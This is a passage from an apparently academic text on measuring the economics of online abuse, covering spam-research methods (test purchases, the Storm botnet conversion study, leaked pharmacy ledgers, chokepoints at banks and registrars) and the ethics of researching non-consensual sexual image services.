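Of these methods, the test purchase contributed most to the spam research because it revealed the acquiring bank. Levchenko and colleagues paid for each order with a different prepaid Visa card. The card issuer gave them the authorisation and settlement records, which identified the bank that received the payment. They also ordered the same kind of product from different shops and compared lot numbers and packaging to see whether apparently separate shops shared a supplier.

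The researchers needed only a few successful purchases from each programme to establish which bank it used, so the purchases didn't have to be a representative sample. Nearly half of the failed orders involved one programme, ZedCash, where the researchers suspected that their many orders had raised fraud concerns. Those failures would have made an estimate of how often spam shops take payment unreliable.

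Paying criminals for research was unusual among academics at the time, so the researchers worked out a protocol with their own legal advisers and the university's general counsel. The only medicines they bought were non-prescription ones, such as herbal products. They bought software only if they already had a licence for it, and they told the publisher what they were doing. They used none of the goods and arranged to destroy nearly all of them. No affiliate programme received more than $277. The university's ethics board considered the study outside its remit because it involved no human subjects, so the researchers had to judge for themselves whether the benefit justified giving money to probable criminals, and they thought it clearly did.

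A payment of $277 was trivial to businesses of this size, and a packet of herbal pills kept in a locked room harms nobody. The protocol worked because the researchers could choose a harmless item from the shop and still learn which bank received the payment.

Levchenko and colleagues also excluded pornography and gambling, both popular subjects of spam, for "institutional and procedural reasons". The study that gives test purchases their reputation therefore included no purchases of sexual material, even lawful material.

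### Why the purchase carries over badly to SNCII

Buying from a nudification service can harm someone in a way that buying the herbal pills did not. The buyer has to send the operator a photograph of a person and receives a sexual image of that person in return. If the person has not consented, the researchers have committed the abuse they set out to study. Destroying their copy afterwards does not help, because the operator may have kept both pictures.

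Gibson and colleagues decided that it would be unethical to send potentially hostile operators pictures of real people, even photographs of their own team members, published stock photographs or pictures of celebrities. They also bought nothing, so they could not create accounts on two of the 20 sites. They recorded only the features that the sites advertised, and argued that these at least show what customers expect and what operators hope to provide.

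Using a picture of an invented adult would avoid exposing a real person, just as *Hack for Hire* did by inventing email users. But the researchers would still be paying for a sexual image and supporting the service, and a computer-made face can resemble a real person. It would also be hard to convince a university that the person pictured could never pass for a child.

The law on sexual images of children is a firmer barrier. Possessing them is a crime in the United States, with no general exception for academic research. A spam researcher who received the wrong pills could lock them away and consult lawyers, but someone who systematically collects the output of nudification services, or downloads every picture from a forum where people share it, may end up possessing illegal images without having looked for them.

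A researcher who does not make a purchase can see on the payment page which methods a site accepts, but without a settlement record will usually not learn which bank handles the card payments. Investigators can partly make up for this by working with payment companies, because a card network can identify a merchant's acquiring bank from its own records, without needing a photograph. The researcher then depends on the company for the decisive evidence, and the company may be unwilling to look for it.

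### What image-abuse researchers do instead

Researchers have responded by collecting as little as they can. Medeiros and colleagues used only text. Of the 282,154 comments they gathered from 4chan, 119,418 had an image or video attached, and their software recorded that there was an attachment without saving it. They took the comments from an archive site, so they neither posted on the forum nor added to its traffic. For Reddit, they used a collection that other researchers had made available.

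Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, also collected no images or videos. They needed only weekly counts of posts and contributors from 4chan and two websites for explicit material. Part of one website was open only to registered users, so they created a free account after checking that the site's terms did not prohibit automated collection.

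Evidence from text alone has gaps. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a sample of 1,000 forum posts to see how many asked for SNCII, but they had only the titles and wording, and they acknowledge that seeing the pictures might have changed how they classified some posts. A researcher also cannot tell from an advert or a grateful reply whether a file works or how realistic the results are, and Herley and Florêncio's objection to the chat-room studies applies here too. The objection is weaker where people give files away, because a cheat has no payment to take.

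Respecting a site's terms can also distort the sample. Medeiros and colleagues left out another 4chan board where they knew people were requesting such images, because they understood that the archives covering it prohibited automated collection. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected nearly half a million posts from that board through an archive and reported that they had broken no site's terms. Both groups took the terms seriously, but their samples gave them different views of 4chan.

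The researchers then have to publish without advertising the abuse. Quoting a forum post exactly would let a reader use a search engine to find the post and the person it discusses. Medeiros and colleagues paraphrased every quotation, and one of them checked that a search did not lead back to the original. They removed the names of users, applications, models and targets, but named some large, well-known companies and websites because the press had already reported on most of them.

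Gibson and colleagues kept all 20 nudification sites anonymous, because links and mentions could bring them visitors and raise their position in search results. Instead of screenshots, they published an artist's sketches of a typical page, which show the options a customer sees without reproducing anyone's body. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also withheld the names of their two explicit websites and asked readers not to try to identify the sites.

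Researchers studying generative-image abuse regularly face a duty to report individual posts, which spam researchers seldom did. When Medeiros and colleagues found text that referred to or targeted minors, they reported the thread to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of online child sexual exploitation. A research team therefore needs to decide who will make such reports, and how quickly, before it starts collecting data.

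The work also affects the researchers. Medeiros and colleagues avoided images, which protected them from the worst of the material, but they still had to read disturbing posts and took breaks as needed. Gibson and colleagues had to view the sites directly. They hired a therapist whom team members could see during open hours or when necessary, and made sure other people on campus did not see their screens.

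Withholding site names and data makes a study hard to check and hard to act on. A payment company, for example, can't close a site's account without knowing which site it is. The usual compromise is to publish what is safe and vet requests for the rest. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro released their data and code with the website names removed, and will give the names to researchers who prove their identity and explain why they need them. Gibson and colleagues published the scheme they used to classify the sites but kept the screenshots and site names in a protected collection. They consider requests from researchers, platforms and policymakers, and may require recipients to store the material securely, share it with nobody else and leave the sites unnamed in publications.

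## Estimating what the operation earns and costs

To judge how much losing a supplier would hurt an operation, a defender also needs to know how profitable the operation is. A small rise in costs can cause a loss for a business that spends $95 to take in $100, while one that spends $10 to take in the same amount can cover the increase from its profits. A defence works when it pushes expected revenue below cost, so a defender needs an estimate of both.

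A spammer's expected profit per message is *qm* − *c*, where *q* is the conversion rate (the probability that a message leads to a sale), *m* is the money the spammer keeps from a sale, and *c* is the cost of sending one message. Spamming is therefore profitable only if *q* is greater than *c*/*m*. Filters lower *q*, pressure on botnets raises *c*, and higher bank charges can lower *m*.

In 2008 researchers could roughly estimate *m* and *c* from the commissions that affiliate programmes offered and the prices that botnet operators charged. Nobody had a well-documented value for the conversion rate, *q*, because it depends on what hundreds of millions of people do with their email. Savage told ;login: that this rate also determines how much spam filters must stop to make the business unprofitable.

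### Measuring sales from inside the Storm botnet

The direct way to measure the conversion rate is to send spam and count the sales, but this raises legal and ethical problems. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich and colleagues instead used messages that Storm was going to send anyway. They infected eight of their own machines in a closed environment, and Storm's software turned these into relays between its master servers and the computers that sent the spam. The relayed instructions included a message template, a list of email addresses and a list of links to insert.

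The researchers' software replaced the links in the instructions passing through it, so the spam led to a copy of the pharmacy on a server they controlled. Visitors could browse and fill a shopping cart, but anyone who clicked on "Checkout" got an error page. The researchers therefore never collected names or card numbers, and they counted each arrival at the checkout as a purchase. They used a code in each link to identify which message had brought the visitor.

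They also had to exclude software that automatically opens links in spam, much of it run by security researchers. These programs appeared to account for only about a tenth of the internet addresses that used a valid code, but they made 87 per cent of all page requests. The table gives the results for 26 days in March and April 2008, after these exclusions.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
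|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages accepted by a mail server | about 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the copied shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

Storm sent about 12.4 million messages for each attempted purchase, and one visitor in 376 tried to buy something. The researchers could not tell how many messages reached an inbox, because every mail provider filters differently. About seven in every 100,000 messages sent to their own Gmail test accounts reached the inbox.

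Most people who clicked did so within a day after the message was sent, but a tenth took between a week and a month. A takedown that needs a day to arrange therefore comes after most of the visits, and a shop has to stay online for weeks to collect all its potential revenue.

Kanich and colleagues repeated the experiment with messages that spread Storm itself by offering an electronic postcard. They replaced the malicious program with a harmless one, and 541 of about 6,500 visitors ran it. From this, they estimated that Storm could gain between 3,500 and 8,500 machines a day during such a campaign. These messages brought in no money directly, but they supplied the computers that sent the pharmacy spam.

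### From 28 purchases to $3.5 million a year

The 28 shopping carts came to $2,731.88, or about $98 each. Storm sent pharmacy spam on only 19 of the 26 days, so revenue was about $105 a day over the whole period and $144 on an active day. Kanich and colleagues estimated that their relays had handled 1.5 per cent of the botnet's spam-sending machines. Dividing by 0.015 gives about $7,000 a day for the whole botnet, or roughly $9,500 on active days. The yearly estimate uses the active days:

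$2,731.88 ÷ 19 ÷ 0.015 × 365 ≈ $3.5 million

This assumes that Storm sent pharmacy spam every day of the year. If it was idle as often as it was during the experiment, the estimate falls to about $2.6 million. The estimate also depends heavily on the 1.5 per cent share. If the true share was 1 per cent, revenue was $5.2 million, and if it was 2 per cent, $2.6 million. The estimate is also subject to chance because it rests on only 28 purchases. If the purchases were independent, a 95 per cent range for the underlying count runs from about 19 to 40, which alone would put yearly revenue between $2.3 million and $5.1 million.

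The experiment could have overestimated sales, because the researchers could not know whether the 28 payments would have gone through. But Savage later said that they had kept their web domains for much longer than real spammers did. This gave blacklists more time to catch the domains, so the experiment probably underestimated sales. Kanich and colleagues warned other researchers not to apply their conversion rates to other spam.

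Even so, the estimate was good enough to reject some of the claims made at the time. An IBM representative had said that Storm was earning close to $2 million a day, which is more than 200 times the measured figure, and none of the uncertainties above is nearly that large.

The researchers assumed that an affiliate programme kept half of each sale, which left the spammer about $50. According to news reports, sending a million messages cost just under $80. A spammer therefore needed 1.6 sales per million messages to break even, and Storm was getting 0.08. Someone who hired a botnet to send the 350 million messages would have paid more than $25,000 to earn about $1,400.

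Since the spam continued, Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves and paying only to develop and maintain their software, perhaps the cost of two or three good programmers. The pharmacy spam and the postcards went to almost the same mix of email providers, which supported the idea that one group was behind both. The researchers hoped that such a thin margin would make spammers vulnerable to new defences, but they had inferred the margin from a quoted price, without seeing anyone's accounts.

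### Counting orders from two receipts

The Storm experiment covered one botnet and a few customers. *Show Me the Money* (Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) described a way to estimate the number of orders placed through a whole affiliate programme. Online shops give each order a number, and common shop software adds one to the last number it issued. All the affiliates of a programme send their customers to the same checkout, so their orders share one sequence of numbers.

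Suppose an investigator places an order on 1 March and receives number 40,000, then places another on 11 March and receives number 43,000. Other customers placed 2,999 orders in between, or about 300 a day. If the average order is worth $60, the programme takes in about $18,000 a day.

This works only if the programme uses a single counter that rises by a fixed step with each order. The researchers tested that assumption on seven pharmacy programmes and three sellers of counterfeit software. When they placed two orders within ten seconds, they nearly always got consecutive numbers. The exception was RX-Promotion, a Russian pharmacy programme whose order numbers were always odd because its counter rose by two each time. Anyone who missed this would have doubled their estimate of the number of orders.

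The order numbers might also have increased with time rather than with each order. They would then have risen at a steady rate, but many were hours ahead of or behind the time a steady rate would predict. The researchers also checked that Mastercard and Visa orders shared the same sequence at the programmes that took both. They collected 324 order numbers, including 122 that affiliates had posted on a forum while complaining about unpaid commissions, and left out six that didn't fit the pattern.

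The method gave totals of more than 82,000 pharmacy orders and 37,000 software orders a month. These were upper limits, because the shops usually issued an order number before checking whether the customer's bank would approve the payment.

To estimate revenue from the number of orders, the researchers needed an average price, which they did not have. For the pharmacies, they tried three substitutes: about $100, from the Storm experiment; the price of the cheapest popular product; and an average of minimum prices, weighted by what customers chose. They based the weights on records from a hacked server that had supplied pictures to shops run by a programme called EvaPharmacy. From the pictures a visitor loaded, they could tell which products went into the shopping cart. EvaPharmacy received about 27,000 orders a month, worth $2.7 million, $1.3 million or $2.4 million at the three prices respectively.

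Leaked records from RX-Promotion's payment processor supported the estimate fairly well. They showed $609,000 in sales over 27 days in 2010, or a little over $58 an order at the estimated 385 orders a day. The weighted average had predicted about $57. Kanich and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the number of orders and underestimated the average price, errors that would offset each other in the revenue estimate.

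### What the leaked ledgers confirmed

A year later, McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues examined the programmes' own records in *PharmaLeaks*. A dispute between RX-Promotion and the owners of two sister programmes, GlavMed and SpamIt, had led to both sides' records being hacked and leaked. GlavMed was open to anyone and relied mostly on manipulated search results, while SpamIt admitted email spammers by invitation. Together the records covered more than $185 million in sales between 2007 and 2010.

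McCoy and colleagues had placed orders with all three programmes in earlier studies, and they found every order in the databases with the correct details. Payments mentioned in leaked chats also matched the ledgers. The researchers accepted that somebody could have altered selected entries, but thought that forging more than two million linked sales records would have cost too much.

The ledgers showed that the order-number method overestimated completed orders. The true volume was 8 to 35 per cent below the estimate, depending on the programme. Some order numbers never reached the database because customers gave up or the shop suspected fraud, and banks declined other orders. But the average completed order was worth $115 at GlavMed and $135 at SpamIt, so multiplying the inflated count by $100 per order gave revenue within 6 per cent of the truth for GlavMed and 13 per cent for SpamIt.

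The crude price estimate from 28 shopping carts was therefore more accurate than the more elaborate weighted average. The weighted average put a GlavMed order at $57, about half of what customers had paid in the preceding years, because it was calculated as if everyone bought one product in the smallest quantity.

The close match for RX-Promotion also looks partly lucky. Its 2010 ledger lists 71,294 completed orders from US customers worth about $12 million, or nearly $170 per order. Expensive controlled painkillers raised that average, and the programme had trouble taking payments for them during the 27 days of the comparison. Still, an outside estimate can get total revenue right while getting both the number of customers and their spending wrong. This matters to a defender who wants to know how many customers an intervention would have to reach.

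The books gave less support to the account of Storm. Its operator, who also ran another botnet, received only $169,000 from SpamIt for directly advertising its shops, although the 2008 extrapolation implied commissions of about $1.75 million a year. This weakens the inference that Storm's operators kept most of the pharmacy income themselves. It doesn't disprove the revenue estimate because, as McCoy and colleagues point out, botnet operators also rented out their networks and worked for other programmes.

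### How much the owners kept

GlavMed and SpamIt together took in $67.7 million in 2009. They paid 37 per cent of it to affiliates and about 10 per cent to process payments. Goods cost 6 per cent and shipping nearly 12 per cent. After refunds, about a third of revenue remained to cover staff, web domains and other overheads. Judging by chats between the owner and the lead operator, the final profit was between 10 and 20 per cent of revenue.

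McCoy and colleagues had RX-Promotion's full monthly accounts for March to September 2010, when sales came to $7.8 million. The table shows where each $100 of sales went.

| Item | Amount per $100 of sales |
|---|---|
| Commissions to affiliates | $38.10 |
| Goods and shipping | $17.60 |
| Payment processing | $13.20 |
| Other costs tied to sales | $1.90 |
| Web domains | $1.50 |
| Servers and hosting | $0.80 |
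| Staff, customer service, fines, marketing and other overheads | $10.50 |
| Profit for the owners | $16.30 |

McCoy and colleagues conclude that even modest economic disruption could threaten such businesses. The accounts support this more strongly for disruption that raises costs than for disruption that reduces sales. Most of RX-Promotion's costs rose and fell with sales, so if its overheads had stayed the same, sales would have had to fall by about 56 per cent before the owners lost money. An extra cost of $17 on every $100 of sales would have wiped out the profit even if the business had kept all its customers.

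The size of each cost therefore helps rank targets. Doubling the price of domains and hosting would have reduced the profit from $16.30 to $14.00, while doubling the price of payment processing would have reduced it to about $3.10. Neither figure includes the sales lost while the operator looks for a replacement, which could be much larger than the added cost. When RX-Promotion temporarily lost card processing for controlled drugs, it lost sales, paid heavy fines and higher average commissions, and made a loss in at least one month.

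Profit figures also overstate the cash that operators had available. Payment companies commonly withheld 10 per cent of the money for up to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. The operators of GlavMed and SpamIt planned for the possibility that they would never receive it.

### Which customers and advertisers mattered

Repeat customers provided 27 per cent of GlavMed's revenue and 38 per cent of SpamIt's. At RX-Promotion, where the records made customers harder to identify, the share was between 9 and 23 per cent. Customers who already know a shop can return without receiving another advert, so better filtering would affect these sales only indirectly. Interrupting payments would affect both new and returning customers.

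The top tenth of affiliates produced between 75 and 90 per cent of each programme's revenue, and the top three to ten individuals produced between 25 and 40 per cent. The median affiliate earned $292 a year at GlavMed and $3,320 at SpamIt, while the five most successful each earned more than $1 million in twelve months. Defenders could therefore remove hundreds of spammers and barely affect sales, so the number removed can be a misleading measure of success.

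The volume of spam was a poor guide to which advertisers earned the most. The operator of MegaD, one of the largest botnets, received $308,000 for advertising SpamIt's shops. The highest earner made $4.6 million, apparently from advertising on the web. A defender deciding which of them to target would have needed sales records or a good substitute.

Removing the top affiliates could do lasting damage because experience seems to matter for sales. Affiliates who joined before 2008 brought in 69 per cent of GlavMed's total revenue and 54 per cent of SpamIt's, although those who joined later had less time to sell. But at least one large affiliate left SpamIt for RX-Promotion, so closing a programme may send its best advertisers to a competitor.

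Payments were concentrated too. GlavMed and SpamIt used 21 payment companies over the years, but three of them handled 84 per cent of the revenue, so those three are worth investigating as possible chokepoints.

### Common errors in estimating criminal income

Analysts can easily mistake revenue for profit. GlavMed and SpamIt had $67.7 million in sales in 2009, but their owners kept between $7 million and $14 million, if the margins in the chats were accurate. The difference matters when a defender estimates how large a fine or how long an interruption the business could survive.

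Estimates based on advertised prices can be too low or too high. The price of the cheapest pack of pills was less than pharmacy customers spent, and the quoted price of sending spam was probably more than botnet owners spent to send it. An investigator who uses a list price needs evidence of what customers buy and whether insiders pay less.

Visits are an even weaker basis for an estimate. About 752,000 internet addresses visited EvaPharmacy shops through the hacked picture server in five days, and only 0.5 per cent of them reached a shopping cart. Visitors from the United States were eight times as likely as those from the Philippines to add a product to the cart. Estimating a nudification service's income from its web traffic therefore requires a conversion rate for that service, because rates from pill shops may not apply to it.

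Finally, victims can lose far more than criminals gain. Reiley and Rao (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost society $100 for every $1 of profit to a spammer, and that the ratio for car theft was about a third of that. Treating society's losses as spammers' profits would therefore overstate those profits a hundredfold and make spammers look far better able to absorb higher costs. It would also be a mistake to assume that abuse does little harm because abusers earn little from it.

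## Finding the resource that is hardest to replace

A defender can use estimates of revenue and cost to judge how large a loss an operator could survive. Choosing a target also requires knowing which supplier the operator would struggle most to replace. Levchenko and colleagues measured how much spam depended on each supplier and compared how cheaply and quickly a seller could find another.

### From a billion links to 13 banks

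Between August and October 2010, the researchers collected links from seven outside spam feeds and from copies of botnet software that they ran under controlled conditions. One program looked up the name servers and hosting addresses for each domain. It repeated the queries until new answers became rare, because some operators rotated a site through thousands of infected computers.

A second program opened links in ordinary web browsers, followed any redirects and saved the resulting page, all within 30 minutes of a link's arrival. It tried nearly 15 million links and got a proper page from more than 6 million. Because spammers often reuse domains, the domains it tried accounted for 98 per cent of all the links.

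The researchers then grouped pages with similar code. Their software cut each page into four-character pieces and added the page to an existing group if the two shared at least three-quarters of their combined distinct pieces. The researchers used keywords such as "pharmacy" and "Rolex" to pick out the groups that sold drugs, replica goods or software. They checked the 675 largest remaining groups and 1,000 random ones for shops the keywords had missed, and found none. Finally, they wrote text patterns to recognise each affiliate programme's shop software. Having the full source code for two programmes, GlavMed and RX-Promotion, made this easier.

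The researchers could not tell from the pages who took the money, so they placed orders. A bank approved the payment in 76 of their 120 attempts. Using the payment records, they traced those 76 payments, including 20 that never completed, to just 13 acquiring banks.

The drugs, herbal products and watches they received also came from 13 suppliers. Levchenko and colleagues did not consider these a bottleneck, because they surmised that there were plenty of other suppliers. That judgement may have been premature. *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration* (Clayton, Moore and Christin, 2015) cites a later survey in which about half of the unlicensed pharmacies appeared to get their stock from at most nine production facilities. A count of suppliers in use is therefore only a starting point, because it doesn't show how many alternatives exist.

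### Registrars, hosts and banks compared

Levchenko and colleagues calculated how much of the spam would stop leading to a sale if the largest registrar withdrew its service, then the two largest, and so on. They did the same for hosting companies and banks. For hosting, they made the strict assumption that a defender had to remove every machine seen serving a domain. The table combines the results with what they knew about replacements.

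| | Registrars | Hosting companies | Acquiring banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest supplier's share, by spam volume | Almost 40% | Just over 10% of web hosting | Over 60% |
| Alternatives | About 900 accredited registrars | Thousands of companies and millions of infected computers | Thousands of banks, but few that knowingly accept high-risk sellers |
| Price of a replacement | Under $1 a domain in bulk | From $30 a month, or $5 to $200 per thousand infected computers | Set-up fees, plus takings that the processor holds back |
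| Time to replace | Very little | Very little | At least five days |

Hosting is a weaker target than its concentration suggests. More than 80 per cent of the spam led to sites on just 100 internet addresses, but another 2,336 addresses hosted the remaining sites, many of them for the same programmes, and an operator could rent more on demand.

The closure of McColo, a hosting company in California, had already shown how quickly operators could recover. In November 2008 both companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off at once. Clayton and colleagues report that industry observers measured falls of 50 to 75 per cent in the world's spam. Within a few weeks McColo's customers had rebuilt their networks, and their only significant permanent loss was some lists of email addresses. Much of the spam that disappeared was easy to filter, so people's inboxes may have changed less than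 the totals suggest.

Banks were harder to replace, because only Visa and Mastercard had enough cardholders in Western countries to reach most of the spammers' customers, and few of their member banks would knowingly serve such sellers. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods.

A seller who applied directly to a bank faced days or weeks of checks by the bank, the card network and a payment processor. Some processors would let a seller use an account in the processor's name, but Levchenko and colleagues found none that could arrange this in less than five days.

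The delay matters more than the fees. One of Kanich and colleagues' estimates from order numbers puts EvaPharmacy's revenue at about $80,000 a day. At that rate, five days without card payments would have cost it up to $400,000 in sales, while a replacement domain cost less than a dollar.

### When registrars tried to stop the spam

Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, compared the domains in spam before and after two interventions by registrars or their overseers.

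For much of 2007 and 2008, a name ending in .cn, China's country domain, cost one yuan, or about 15 US cents. Spammers bought these names in bulk and abandoned them once they appeared on blacklists. On 14 December 2009, the organisation that manages .cn began requiring paper documents and restricted who could register. The lowest reported price rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost immediately. From mid-January they were registering as many Russian .ru names as they had once registered Chinese ones, and the total volume of spam did not change. They kept advertising .cn sites for six weeks after the new rules took effect, probably because they had a stock of names to use up. Much of the fall in registrations came before the announcement, which makes it slightly harder to attribute the fall to the new rules. Liu and colleagues suggest that some spammers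 may have heard about the change early.

Hardly any spammers paid the new price. The change cost them the difference between the old price of a .cn name and the price of the next cheapest name that would do the same job. For any resource, a defender can raise an operator's costs only as far as the price of the best remaining substitute.

The other episode involved a single company, eNom, a registrar with about 8 per cent of the world market. In September 2010 it agreed to act on reports from LegitScript, which vets online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues followed 1,223 domain names registered with eNom that pharmacy spam had advertised. eNom froze 825 of them, or 67 per cent, and owners moved another 151 to other registrars. RX-Promotion accounted for 100 of these transfers, all within three days in late October, which looks like an attempt to avoid the next round of freezes.

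Owners could not transfer a frozen name, so some spammers lost something they had paid for. The effect on spam overall was small, because eNom held only 9 per cent of the 14,286 pharmacy names in the sample. eNom also acted late, with most of the freezes coming on 22 December, more than seven weeks after the last spam in the sample. Earlier research on Storm had put the average working life of an advertised domain at under six days. Even the 67 per cent may overstate the policy's effect, since 47 per cent of the names at other registrars also disappeared before their registrations ran out.

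Liu and colleagues concluded that action by one registrar or one country was unlikely to work. They proposed stricter checks worldwide, such as a photo ID requirement, through ICANN, which accredits registrars. This would leave spammers with fewer places to register domains, but the checks would also apply to everyone else who buys one.

### How well the finding about banks holds up

Levchenko and colleagues predicted that sellers would find banks hard to replace, and they kept buying from the main programmes for four months to test this. Many of the programmes still used the same bank at the end. Most of the others had switched to a bank already on the list, and only one new bank appeared, Bank Standard in Azerbaijan.

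The researchers took this as evidence that few banks were available. That inference is weaker than it looks, because the one new bank had taken on three of the four largest programmes, RX-Promotion, Mailien and GlavMed, which together accounted for about 59 per cent of the spam volume. All three moved around 25 January 2011, so some of the biggest sellers could evidently leave Azerigazbank, the most important bank in the study, and carry on trading. The researchers did not know why the programmes moved. If Azerigazbank had dropped them, they recovered well, but if they left by choice, the move is weak evidence of how they would cope with being forced out.

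Nobody is known to have been putting much pressure on these sellers. They were not hiding what they sold. Each card payment carries a code for the type of business, and 85 per cent of the pharmacy purchases had the correct code for drug stores. Sellers who have no trouble at one bank have no reason to look for another, so these sellers may have used only a few banks partly because nobody had yet forced them to find more. The later campaign against their merchant accounts was a much better test.

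The 95 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that every site of a programme or brand used the bank found in the test purchases, since the researchers could not buy from all 69,002 domains. Their repeat orders mostly supported this, but DrugRevenue, a smaller pharmacy programme, retried one failed payment through two other banks in quick succession, so it clearly had several accounts ready. The study also used only Visa cards, so a programme that sent Mastercard payments to a different bank would have looked more dependent on one bank than it was.

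Finally, the 95 per cent figure is a share of spam, not of sales. Counterfeit software made up only about 2 per cent of the spam volume, but three software sellers received nearly a third of the orders that Kanich and colleagues estimated for ten drug and software programmes. None of the software purchases that Levchenko and colleagues made went through the three leading banks, so those banks would have handled at most 69 per cent of the estimated orders.

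That comparison also has problems, because some of the orders came from search results instead of email, some never led to a payment, and the ten programmes exclude ZedCash, a large customer of the bank in St Kitts. The broader conclusion still holds. A single Latvian bank served all three software sellers in the original purchases, so a defender who relied on the order data would have needed to deal with four banks instead of three.

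### Refusing payment at the customer's bank

Levchenko and colleagues doubted that the seemingly obvious response to this finding, putting pressure on the sellers' banks, would work fast enough. A seller might open an account at a new bank before anyone had persuaded the old one to close the existing account. The sales might also be legal in the bank's country.

They proposed instead that the customers' banks in the United States keep a list of acquiring banks that served spam shops and refuse certain online payments to them, such as those with the code for drug stores. Investigators could update the list with a few test purchases whenever a programme changed banks. American card issuers had set a precedent by refusing certain payments to gambling sites.

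The plan relies on defenders moving faster than sellers. Suppose a programme needs five days to arrange an account, and investigators need two days to find it and add the bank to the list. A programme that looks for a new account only after losing the old one can take payments on two days out of every seven. One that always has the next account ready may have almost no interruption, so DrugRevenue's spare banks are a bad sign for the proposal.

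The refusals would also affect honest online pharmacies that used a listed bank. Levchenko and colleagues saw a legal basis for refusing payment for prescription drugs, counterfeit brands and pirated software, but thought it would be harder to justify for herbal products, which were largely unregulated. They expected significant political difficulties.

### Why abuse concentrates

Researchers who find that most of a crime passes through a few suppliers often recommend removing those suppliers. Clayton and colleagues reviewed a decade of such findings and argue that the recommendation makes sense only if one knows why the crime is concentrated there.

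Criminals sometimes depend on a few specialists because the work requires rare skills, costly equipment or trusted partners that are hard to replace. In a 2014 study, one business, Gold Coders, supplied the software for about three-quarters of the fraudulent online investment schemes, which made it easy for newcomers to start one. Taking away such a supplier could force many criminals to acquire skills they lack.

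Abuse can also collect in one place through inertia. If careful hosting companies remove criminal sites and careless ones do not, most of the surviving sites will be at the careless companies, even if no criminal sought them out. Some criminals also copy a method because it seems to work. In either case, the criminals may have plenty of alternatives they have never needed to consider.

Some apparent concentrations are artefacts of the data. PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites, contained about 40 per cent of all phishing links but every link that imitated PayPal, so researchers who relied on it kept finding that PayPal was the most attacked brand. A very active group can have a similar effect. In 2007 and 2008 one gang sent about two-thirds of all phishing links, which made its unusual hosting technique look far more important to phishing than it was.

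Spam had few sellers too. Three programmes accounted for 59 per cent of the volume, so a few banks would have dominated the figures even if hundreds had been willing to serve such businesses. Levchenko and colleagues' findings on the difficulty of opening an account are a stronger argument for treating banks as a chokepoint.

Clayton and colleagues recommend four checks before anyone acts on a concentration:

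1. Establish that it is real and that the choice of data did not create it.
2. Find a structural reason for it, and explain how removing the resource would disrupt the crime.
3. Predict what the criminals will do next, especially whether they can easily find a substitute.
4. Find out whether the people who control the resource are willing to act and have an interest in doing so.

The last check can rule out a target that passes the others. Clayton and colleagues note that police officers whose promotion depends on the number of arrests or solved cases may gain more from closing many small websites than from pursuing one payment processor. Incentives can also help, as when researchers compared infection rates among Dutch internet providers and found two with far more infected customers than the rest. Employees at those two providers used the comparison to persuade management to spend more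 on cleaning up customers' computers, and within months both matched or beat their competitors.

### An invented market with five sellers

The most concentrated resource can be a poor target. Suppose five sellers, A to E, earn $2,000, $1,000, $500, $300 and $200 a day. All five use the same hosting company, and all but B use the same registrar. A and B share a bank, while the others each have their own. The defender can make only one of the shared suppliers withdraw.

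The sellers' loss is the cost of the replacements plus the earnings they forgo while arranging them.

| Shared supplier | Sellers affected | Cost of replacements | Days to replace | Earnings forgone | Total loss | Defender's cost | Loss per $1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | 5 | $250 | 0.25 | $1,000 | $1,250 | $1,000 | $1.25 |
| Registrar | 4 | $80 | 0.1 | $300 | $380 | $1,000 | $0.38 |
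| Bank | 2 | $4,000 | 10 | $30,000 | $34,000 | $10,000 | $3.40 |

The bank is the best target by a wide margin, even though it serves only two of the five sellers and dealing with it costs the defender ten times as much as dealing with the hosting company. Those two sellers bring in three-quarters of the money, and each needs ten days to find another bank. The hosting company serves all five sellers, but losing it costs them less than eight hours' earnings.

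The ranking depends heavily on the ten-day replacement time. If A and B each have a second account ready and lose only one day, their lost earnings drop to $3,000 and their total loss to $7,000. The defender then causes only 70 cents of loss per dollar spent, and hosting becomes the better target. An error in the replacement time can therefore matter much more than an error in the number of sellers affected.

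The calculation also leaves out the customers. If A's customers spend the ten days buying from C, D and E, A loses a lot of money but the total amount of abuse hardly falls.

### What prices reveal about scarcity

When suppliers sell openly, their prices quickly indicate how scarce a resource is. RX-Promotion's leaked accounts fit the finding about banks, since the programme spent nearly six times as much on payment processing as on domains, servers and hosting. But part of that difference compensated the processors for taking a risk, so it does not measure scarcity alone.

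The best current example of price tracking is an index of the fees charged to verify fake accounts. Most online platforms text a code to anyone who registers, and sellers with thousands of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) announced the index, which tracks these fees daily for more than 500 platforms. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the index's creators, called the need for a phone number and a SIM card a "choke point" that researchers can use to measure the trade.

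Over the year to July 2025, the average fee was $4.93 for a Japanese phone number and $3.24 for an Australian one, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require buyers to show photo ID. This suggests that regulation can make phone numbers scarcer in a country.

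An expensive Japanese number is little obstacle to a manipulator who can use a Russian one for 8 cents, so the price matters most where a foreign number won't do. The researchers examined prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12 per cent for Telegram and 15 per cent for WhatsApp, where other users can see an account's phone number and thus its country. They found no link with elections for Facebook or Instagram, where someone can register an account in one country and use it to post about politics in another.

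As the price rises on Telegram and WhatsApp show, a price can also go up because more people want to buy, with no change in supply. A defender who had acted against SIM sellers just before an election might have mistaken the increase for a sign of success.

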